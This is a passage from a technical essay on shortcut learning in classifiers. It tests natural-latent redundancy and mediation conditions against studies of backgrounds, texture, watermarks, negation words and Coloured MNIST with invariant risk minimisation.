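| Birds on the matching background | Background misses redundancy by | Label misses redundancy by | Constant misses mediation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.388 | 0.394 |
| 95% | 0.287 | 0.243 | 0.538 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.710 |
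| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.771 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.782 |

At 90%, the background has a larger total error than a constant does. Its error would fall below a tenth of a bit only if the training set contained about 62 exceptions or fewer, instead of 240. Yet even with 240 exceptions, the network whose training was stopped early misclassified almost all the examples in its worst group.

Dharmasiri and colleagues instead measure the strength of a spurious association by the largest value of $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$ over all labels $y$ and attributes $a$ in the dataset. In Waterbirds this is 3.67, because water is 3.67 times as common behind waterbirds as in the training set overall. Averaging the logarithm of the same ratio over all the training pictures gives the mutual information of 0.538 bits. A small group of pictures can raise the maximum, whereas the average weights each combination by how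 often it occurs.

### A feature and its link to a label

When the variables are patches of a photograph, the candidate latent is the type of scene, and accepting it as a concept means agreeing that land and water are worth distinguishing. When the variables are the background and the label, the candidate is a single variable that both reveal. Accepting that one means treating "waterbird" and "on water" as two names for the same thing, and only this claim involves the association that misleads classifiers.

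*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute, and the same attribute can have such associations with several labels. The term therefore applies to water's association with a label, not to water itself.

The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background gives no information about the label. The only exact natural latent over background and label is therefore a constant, and the background fails the redundancy condition by a full bit because the label doesn't help predict it. A patch of lake still shows water as clearly as it did in the training set, so the new proportions removed the correlation between background and label without changing the background feature.

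In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made a similar change to training data. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one version of the training set, they gave each object the background of a randomly chosen class, so the backgrounds were still visible in every picture but no longer predicted the labels. A network trained on these pictures classified backgrounds alone with 15% accuracy, barely above the 11% expected by chance. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on objects with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original photographs.

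A defender of natural latents can use this distinction to answer much of the objection about backgrounds. The type of scene counts as a feature under the definition, which seems right, and its link with the label is only weakly supported when the two agree 95% of the time. This answer fails when the agreement is perfect, as in a test that *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes. The test uses unedited photographs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with training pictures selected so that each animal appears against only one kind of background, for example snow for one and grass for the other. Background and label are then the same variable in the training distribution. A network can separate the animal from the snow only if it uses something it learned in earlier training, and the test is designed to check whether it does.

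### Habitat in real photographs

In Waterbirds, birds and backgrounds are correlated only because of the 95% rule. In natural photographs, the correlation usually comes from habitat. Polar bears appear on ice because they hunt there, and photographers go to the Arctic to photograph them.

Habitat is a plausible approximate mediator between an animal and its background. Once an observer knows that a picture comes from the Arctic coast, the shape of the ice adds little information about the species. The habitat can usually be inferred from the background, but not always from the animal. A polar bear nearly determines the habitat, while a crow could be in a forest, a field or a car park. Habitat is therefore close to a natural latent for specialised species, but it fails the redundancy condition for adaptable ones.

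Camera traps show how much classifiers can depend on the place where their training images were taken. These cameras take pictures when they detect heat or movement, and because they stay in one spot, the background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken there on other days and on images from nine of the others.

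| What the network saw | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| The animal, cropped from the image | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved both error rates, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at locations seen in training. The overall mix of species was similar at the two sets of locations, so Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the difference. Lighting, viewpoint and type of camera also vary between sites, and a crop keeps traces of all three. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* also gives a real example of the cow on the beach. A commercial image tagger detected a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its five main tags for a cow on a beach included "Water" and "Seashore" and no animal.

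If each observable is a picture from the same camera on a different day, the location is a near-natural latent, as the hospital was for X-rays of different patients. The location also helps predict which animals will appear, because each site in the dataset has its own distribution of species. A biologist could reasonably use that information to sort next month's pictures from the same cameras, but it would be a mistake to keep using it after moving the cameras. *WildIng* (2026) uses the images from the Southwest together with others from the Serengeti to test whether a model still performs well when the continent changes.

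Xiao and colleagues measured how well backgrounds predict labels in a broader set of photographs. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy over the nine classes. By Fano's inequality, a background that allows 50% accuracy leaves at most 2.5 of the 3.17 bits of uncertainty about the class, so it supplies at least 0.67 bits, or about a fifth. The background in Waterbirds supplies 69% of the information needed to determine the label. The figure for natural photographs is only a lower bound, but it suggests that their backgrounds supply a much smaller share.

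Networks made considerable use of this weaker signal. When Xiao and colleagues replaced each background with one from a random class instead of the same class, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. For 87.5% of objects, some background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. About 35% of images needed their background to be classified correctly. However, more accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by a change of background, so using context does not necessarily make a model fragile.

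Many backgrounds suggest a group of related classes rather than a single class. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, digitally removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled in the gaps, which left 1,137 scenes. Choosing among 1,000 classes, six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of these scenes on average. When the models were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. One would expect this pattern if the background reveals a habitat or setting that many classes share.

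Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto scenes whose original objects varied in how similar they were to the pasted ones. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as similarity decreased, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the least. Nature scenes caused most of the interference, while human settings more often helped. The steady decline depends on how similarity is measured. The main measure came from the internal structure of image classifiers, and measures based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave different curves.

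Their study also found that, in one type of network that processes images in patches, many patches sometimes pointed to the right object even though the network's final answer was wrong. A simple correction based on the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the correction. This shows that a model can represent a core feature without using it. It doesn't show that each original patch reveals the object, because the network mixes information between patches as it processes them.

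### What CLIP learned about habitats

CLIP trains on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, so nobody arranged its backgrounds to match particular labels. It still connects birds with their usual surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports its accuracy on Waterbirds:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
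| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP was 18.2 points less accurate on waterbirds when they appeared on land. The 95% rule cannot explain this, because it describes a training set that this version of CLIP did not need for the task. The more likely cause is that waterbirds are associated with water in the world and in the pictures people take. Sagawa and colleagues only chose how strong that association would be in their dataset. A similar association makes CLIP struggle with spiders on beaches. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP was around 42% accurate on these pictures when it had to tell spiders from crabs, which is worse than guessing.

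*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests such associations without pasting. It introduces CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows the animals in their typical habitats, and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different designs and training data all learned the spurious features, but that these features had limited influence on models trained on ImageNet. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

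Other results make the comparison less clear. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the gaps between the two parts of CounterAnimal. Natural photographs of a species in an unusual place may also differ in pose, distance or lighting, a problem that pasting avoids. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on a different collection of misleading images, including 50 known artefacts of ImageNet, and found it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. Which kind of model looks more robust may therefore depend on which model's mistakes the test set covers.

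### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, measure a dataset's spuriousness in bits, so their work is a close relative of the calculations above. They divide each picture into core features $F$, such as the bird, and spurious features $B$, such as the background. Partial information decomposition then splits what the two reveal about the label into four parts:

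$$I(Y; F, B) = \mathrm{Uni}(Y\!:\!B \mid F) + \mathrm{Uni}(Y\!:\!F \mid B) + \mathrm{Red}(Y\!:\!F, B) + \mathrm{Syn}(Y\!:\!F, B)$$

Unique information is available from one source but not the other. Redundant information is available from either. Synergistic information is available only from both together, as when reading a message requires both the encrypted text and the key.

Ordinary mutual information does not determine how large the parts are, so the decomposition needs one further definition. Halder and colleagues use

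$$\mathrm{Uni}(Y\!:\!B \mid F) = \min_{Q} I_Q(Y; B \mid F)$$

where $Q$ ranges over all distributions that keep the true relationship between $Y$ and $F$ and between $Y$ and $B$, but may change how $F$ and $B$ vary together. The minimum is zero exactly when someone who has only $F$ could generate a substitute for $B$, possibly with some randomness, that would be just as useful for predicting the label. The redundant part follows by subtraction, as $I(Y; B) - \mathrm{Uni}(Y\!:\!B \mid F)$.

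Halder and colleagues propose measuring spuriousness by the background's unique information. To estimate it, they trained a network to sort the birds and the backgrounds into clusters, then counted how often each combination of clusters occurred with each label. They compared the original Waterbirds training set with a version sampled equally from the four groups.

| | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
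| Unique to the background | 0.1669 bits | 0.0001 |
| Unique to the bird | less than 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| Redundant | 0.0057 | 0.0026 |
| Synergistic | 0.0184 | 0.0233 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 29.75% | 86.60% |

Balancing the groups almost eliminated the background's unique information, and worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Training on pictures whose backgrounds combined land and water had a similar effect. But this relationship between unique information and worst-group accuracy did not hold across datasets. In a simpler dataset that pairs images of cars and trucks with handwritten digits, the spurious digits had 0.1728 bits of unique information, slightly more than the backgrounds in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy was 90.73%.

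The estimates for the bird are also surprisingly low. Since the species determines the label, a perfect view of the bird would supply all 0.782 bits of information about it. The clusters captured less than 1% of that, compared with about a third of what the background supplies. With perfect features, the decomposition of the original training set would be completely different:

- unique to the background: 0 bits;
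- unique to the bird: 0.243 bits;
- redundant: 0.538 bits;
- synergistic: 0 bits.

On these figures, the proposed measure would not count Waterbirds as spurious at all, whatever the proportion of exceptions. The measured value of 0.1669 bits therefore reflects how much harder it was for the clustering network to recognise the birds than the backgrounds. This may make the value useful, since a classifier is also likely to prefer the feature that is easier to extract. But the value depends on both the features and the method used to extract them, whereas the natural latent conditions depend only on the distribution. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect their estimates, and that someone must first decide which features are core and which are spurious.

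Their "redundant information" also differs from the redundancy condition. It measures information about a chosen target, here the label, whereas the redundancy condition has no separate target and requires every observable to determine the whole latent. Every patch of a lake may reveal water and so satisfy the condition, but in the balanced test set those patches share no information about the type of bird. Conversely, the bird and the background in the training set have 0.538 bits of redundant information about the label, even though the background alone does not determine the label.

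The two ideas coincide if the target is the latent itself. For a latent $\Lambda$ over two observables, the redundancy condition holds exactly when

$$\mathrm{Red}(\Lambda\!:\!X_1, X_2) = H(\Lambda)$$

When the label is the latent and the bird and background are the observables, the two sides are 0.538 and 0.782 bits. The gap of 0.243 bits is the same redundancy error calculated for the label from the four counts. If every bird were on its matching background, the gap would close and neither source would have any unique information. The measure of spuriousness would then be zero, even though this is the one case where the training set gives no way to tell the bird from the background.

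## Texture, watermarks and single words

Hospital signatures and scene backgrounds can appear in almost every part of an image, and networks rely on both. If they do so because these cues are present in so many regions, cues found in only one place should make weaker shortcuts. One way to test this is to compare texture, which covers whole surfaces, with a watermark or a single word, which occupies one spot.

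### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

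| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks were trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. This network's answer matched the shape 81% of the time.

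Texture is a less obvious example of a spurious feature than the ground under a cow. Elephants do have elephant skin, and a classifier that recognises it will be right about nearly every photograph of an elephant. The classifier fails on drawings, toys and statues, so whether texture is spurious depends on whether the designers care about those.

### What one patch shows

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. This is close to the redundancy condition, since any sufficiently large patch of the region is enough to estimate those statistics. If a picture contains only a texture, and distant patches share only its statistics, the type of texture is a natural latent over those patches for the same reason that temperature is a natural latent over chunks of gas. Fur covers only part of a photograph of an animal, but it usually covers many more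 patches than any one body part does.

Global shape depends on how the parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolated this property by generating pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, from the same 16 square patches. If the two arrangements are equally common, someone who sees one patch without knowing its position still has a full bit of uncertainty about which animal the picture shows. Seeing all 16 patches without their positions wouldn't help either. Global shape therefore fails redundancy completely, because the information is entirely in the arrangement.

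Some networks do well on these anagrams, which they should not if redundancy across patches determined what networks learn. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and counted a pair as correct only if the model recognised both objects. With nine possible categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. ViT-B/16, an image classifier trained on labels, scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a model of the same design trained on captioned images, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. DINOv2 scored 61.1%, so it learned a good deal about how parts fit together, even though its training compares crops of a single image and might be expected to favour whatever every crop shows. Its score collapsed when the researchers prevented patches in its middle layers from exchanging information with distant patches.

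They also found that training on stylised images had little or no effect on the anagram score, although it greatly increases how often networks choose shape on the elephant-skinned cats. A network can therefore choose shape more often without getting much better at recognising arrangements, perhaps because it has only stopped using texture.

### The texture bias reconsidered

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the original experiment. Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin extends far beyond the cat, so many patches show the texture but none of the shape. Texture therefore had a larger advantage in redundancy than it would have in an ordinary photograph.

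An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of advantage matters. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used 256 unfamiliar objects, each with one of 16 simple outlines and one of 16 textures. As the objects got larger, and so showed more of their texture, most models based fewer of their choices on shape, but a ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method did the opposite.

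Burgert and colleagues used ordinary images without conflicting cues. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly preserves edges.

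| Accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. Shuffling leaves each piece of the 6 × 6 grid intact, so any feature that a network could read from a single piece, about 37 pixels wide, should survive. This network still lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Most of what it used must have extended across several pieces, unless the artificial edges between them caused the loss. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled blocks may affect a network for reasons unrelated to shape, and that their filter weakens texture without removing it. Similar shuffling hardly affected the classifiers that identified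 the source of chest X-rays, though those classifiers had trained on shuffled images.

Small patches contain a lot of information about ImageNet classes. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that cannot combine details from distant parts of an image. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. This result doesn't show that any one square identifies the class, because a BagNet pools evidence from the entire image. Similarly, a vote among weak clues did not make the hospital a redund. The result also doesn't show that an unrestricted network works the same way.

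Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found other problems with the elephant-skinned cats. Many of the images hardly show one of their two cues. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average, so they usually named neither. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In *FlexiViT* (2022), for example, models that divided images into larger patches had higher shape scores mainly because they were worse at recognising textures.

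Kim and colleagues made 6,000 cleaner images that present shape and texture separately, with ten classes for each, such as hourglasses for shape and brain coral for texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the original ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the original images combine both cues in one picture. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, greater sensitivity to either cue went with higher accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that networks benefit from both.

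Redundancy therefore explains the texture results poorly. Texture does seem to have more influence when a picture contains more of it, but the basic ResNet-50 relied most on a feature that few patches reveal. The type of image also matters, since Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

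### A valley of confused abstractions

Texture bias looks like a counterexample to the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, since people and networks learned different features from the same objects. One reply uses a curve drawn by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, to show how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Simple models are easy to understand. Models of middling capability are harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer again. On this account, texture bias occurs in models of middling capability and should disappear as models improve.

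Some evidence fits this pattern. AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared, chose shape more often than the other three. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that an image model several times larger than its predecessors balanced shape and texture more like people do than any earlier model had. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reported that this model chose shape 87% of the time, and found less texture bias in CLIP models than in models trained on labels. Kim and colleagues measured a significant preference for shape in every CLIP and DINOv2 model they tested.

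Capability cannot fully explain the change, though, because training alone can produce it. The two ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' table both have 25.6 million parameters and almost the same accuracy on intact images, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. The two models with anagram scores of 23.6% and 77.8% also have the same design and similar ImageNet accuracy. If there is a valley, a model can leave it without getting larger or more accurate on the standard test.

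A related suggestion is that people learn from moving scenes while image classifiers see only snapshots, so models trained on video should rely more on shape. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained on video, called VITO, with edge drawings, blurred pictures and other images that are hard to recognise without shape. The gap between its accuracy and people's was 0.157, compared with 0.215 for a network trained on labelled photographs and 0.392 for R3M, another model trained on video. R3M was also only 13% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its failure may have little to do with shape. VITO used a specially selected set of videos and an extra attention mechanism, so motion may not fully explain its better result.

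Natural latents make the video prediction less clear. If the observables are the frames of a video instead of the patches of a picture, each frame can show the whole animal, so its global shape may become redundant across frames. That would remove shape's disadvantage but not give it a clear advantage over texture, because texture is also redundant across frames, and an animal's outline changes more than its fur does when it turns around.

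When the variables are image patches, texture comes closer than shape to satisfying the redundancy condition, so it is the more natural feature under the definition. People who consider texture bias a case of confused abstraction have the usual, opposite intuition that shape is the better abstraction. By the definition's standard, a network that relied on texture would not be using a confused abstraction.

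### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Many of the ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or someone who works there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues discovered in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that networks use this watermark to recognise cartons. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set have the watermark, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of the validation set as a whole.

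Li and colleagues measured the effect by adding a translucent watermark to every validation image, and called the watermarked set ImageNet-W. Their watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", because they had found that a watermark's presence matters more than its content. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points.

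Mistaking things for cartons explains only part of that fall. The average probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, a large rise but much smaller than the loss of accuracy. The watermark may also hide part of the object or disturb the network in other ways. The effect on real cartons is more specific, because the watermark makes networks more accurate on them. ResNet-50 gained 40 points on cartons, and the average gain was 26.7. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images gained 52 points, so training against texture did not protect it from the watermark. CLIP models gained between 12 and 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of captioned web images on which some of these models trained.

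The watermark, like the metal token on an X-ray, fails the redundancy condition over the regions of one image, because you can't tell from a corner of the photograph whether the watermark is present. The error in bits is tiny only because the feature is rare, as with pneumonia at NIH.

The watermark is also a poor natural latent over an image and its label. Suppose half of the carton images have it and no other images do. An observer who sees the watermark then knows the label is "carton", but an image without it may still show a carton. Overall, the watermark supplies only 46% of the information about whether an image is a carton, so it leaves more than half of what the image and this label share unexplained.

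### Negation words

In text, a single word can be a comparable shortcut. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For one widely used dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three new sentences for each caption, one for each relation. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues described regularities in the workers' sentences, known as annotation artefacts. An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction.

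A classifier that reads only the second sentence can often identify the correct label, even though the label describes how the two sentences are related. Models that read both sentences also do worse on examples whose labels can't be guessed from the second sentence alone.

If the observables are the words of the second sentence, negation fails the redundancy condition. In "Nobody is riding a bicycle", the words after "Nobody" barely indicate that the sentence is negated. Negation also fails if the observables are the two sentences, because the worker chose the negation after reading the caption, and the caption hardly predicts it.

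The core feature is no better as a natural latent over the two sentences. Every caption received one sentence of each kind, so the caption alone leaves all 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the label. A relation between two texts generally can't be determined from either text alone. The sentences mostly share a subject, such as bicycles, so a natural latent over them would be closer to a topic than to the label.

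When the observables are parts of a single input, watermarks and negation words both fail the redundancy condition, yet models rely on them. So at least with observables of this kind, a feature can become a shortcut without meeting the conditions for a natural latent.

### Several sentences by one annotator

Grouping several sentences by the same worker might change this conclusion, much as grouping pictures from one farm did. Suppose half of the workers use a negation in 60% of the contradictions they write and the other half in 10%. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of worker wrote a given contradiction. If each observable is one contradiction, and negation is the only clue, 0.79 bits remain after seeing it. If each observable is a batch of 20 contradictions by the same worker, about 0.02 bits remain. The worker's habit is then very nearly a natural latent, provided the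 batches have nothing else in common.

This latent is the rate at which a worker uses negation to express contradiction, so it is closely related to the shortcut. But, as with the farms, it is a natural latent only because the sources differ. If all the workers used negation in 60% of their contradictions, the only natural latent would be a constant.

A classifier benefits most from the habit when every worker has it, because negation is then a reliable sign of contradiction throughout the dataset. In the mixed group, negation appears in only 35% of contradictions. Making an artefact more widespread can therefore strengthen the shortcut while removing the natural latent. Pooling several datasets would make the habit detectable again if it differed between them, but a network trained on one dataset can exploit it without that comparison.

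### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, uses two properties to explain which features a network relies on. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training set. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In the paper's terms, a shortcut feature is more available and less predictive than the core feature, and a network has a shortcut bias if it relies on the shortcut feature more than that feature's predictivity justifies.

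Hermann and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets generated from two hidden features, varying how well each feature predicted the label and the properties that might make it easier to extract. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. A theoretical analysis based on neural tangent kernels, which approximate the training of very wide networks, was consistent with this result. In more natural datasets, they found that some changes to a feature's availability increased the bias of models used in practice.

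A bold watermark across the middle of a photograph is easy to extract, and so is the word "nobody", which would explain why both become shortcuts despite failing the redundancy condition. This ease of extraction, or availability, could also explain why some of the maze agents kept heading for the corner even when 1% or more of their training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Being visible in many places may make a feature more available, as the results with larger objects suggest, but other properties can too.

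The natural latent conditions cannot measure availability, because they do not depend on how each observable encodes its information. Dimming the watermark to a hundredth of its strength in noise-free images would still leave it detectable in every image, so the entropies, mutual information and approximation errors would not change. Any reversible change to an observable also preserves these quantities, even scrambling the pixels of each patch in a fixed pattern. Such changes could make a feature much harder for a network to learn, so mediation and redundancy errors cannot, in general, be used to predict which of several features a network will use.

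### A ranking of features in text

If every feature had a fixed availability for a given model, it should be possible to rank features in advance. An informal experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, came close to doing this for text. In one example, a classifier learned from Spanish code and English prose, so language and type of text were perfectly correlated. It then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language.

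The experiment covered 37 features, including slang spelling, emotional tone and lying, in 663 pairs. For each pair, the classifier trained on passages in which the two features agreed and then labelled passages in which they conflicted. Let $d_{AB}$ be the average log-odds with which it followed feature $A$ over feature $B$ in those conflicts. A single number for each feature, its strength $s$, predicted the result well:

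$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and 96.5% of the time for a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The evidence is provisional because AI agents wrote much of the code, and the researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong.

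Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both are visible in nearly every sentence. Lying and flattery were among the weakest. This apparent preference for redundant features depends partly on the method of classification. The main probe averaged the model's activity over the whole passage, so a cue confined to one word contributed little to the average. Fine-tuning does not average this way, and it gave many inserted marks, such as a planted word or string, far more weight than their effect on the average suggested. The probe and fine-tuning rankings had a correlation of only 0.63.

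One variation made weak features more redundant without changing the pairs. For lying, every sentence in a passage became a blatant falsehood, so a knowledgeable reader could detect the lie from any one of them. Across the features that could be changed this way, the variation moved the fine-tuned classifiers by an average of 3.7 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 40. When a classifier clearly followed one feature over the other, the odds were often more than 20,000 to 1, so the variation usually changed which feature it followed only when the odds had been close to even. Classifiers trained on truthful emotional passages and false unemotional ones still sorted by emotion, even when every sentence in the false passages was a blatant falsehood.

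Adding exceptions to the training data also weakened the stronger feature, but the effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data. The approximation errors depend only on the share. In the toy dataset of shapes and colours, colour has a mediation error of 0.469 bits with ten exceptions among 100 images, and 0.011 bits with ten among 10,000. By this measure, colour is a poor natural latent in the smaller set and an excellent one in the larger. Yet if the finding carries over to images, the ten exceptions would reduce a classifier's reliance on colour by about the same amount in both sets.

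## Coloured digits whose correlation changes between environments

In Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, thousands of training images break the association between colour and label, but an ordinary network still relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. The training images come in two sets, and colour predicts the label more reliably in one than in the other. The calculations so far have mostly used one distribution at a time, so they could not take this difference into account.

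### Red and green digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. They defined three environments, which are distributions over the same variables, and produced each image as follows:

1. Digits from 0 to 4 receive a preliminary label of 0, and digits from 5 to 9 receive a 1.
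2. A random 25% of these labels flip, which gives the final labels.
3. The digit takes the colour that goes with its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except in a fixed share of cases, where it takes the other colour.

The core feature, called "shape" below, is whether the digit belongs to the lower or the upper group. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment.

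*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same three environments, puts 30,000 images in each training set, so about 9,000 of the 60,000 images have the wrong colour. The best rule for the pooled set is still to go by colour alone, which is right 85% of the time. Adding the shape does not help, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a classifier that recognised every bird would beat one that used the background.

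### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues explain their method with cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in a set from another country do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which suggests that a classifier should not rely on it. Shuffling the two sets together hides this variation. MNIST's creators similarly mixed the work of different writers, which made the training and test sets alike but discarded information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

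Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation $\varphi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which predicts the label from those features. It looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \text{ for every } e$$

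Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the expected label given the features must be the same in all environments. A representation that keeps only colour violates it, because a red digit has label 1 in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, while one that keeps only shape satisfies it, because shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of cases in both. A representation that discards everything also satisfies it here, much as a constant is always a redund, so the method also needs the first part of the objective, which rewards accurate predictions.

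This problem is hard to solve directly, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, that fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e} R^e(\varphi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \varphi) \right\|^2$$

The penalty is zero if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the penalty and ordinary accuracy.

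| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network's 87.4% is above the 85% achievable from colour and shape, so it had probably memorised some of the training images. It did worse than chance in the test because it relied mostly on colour. IRM came within about six points of a network given no colour information, although IRM's training did not specify colour as the feature to ignore.

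### Where the method fails

The theory behind IRM covers linear models. For these, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across enough training environments extends to all other environments, provided the training environments are sufficiently varied. Larger representations require more training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

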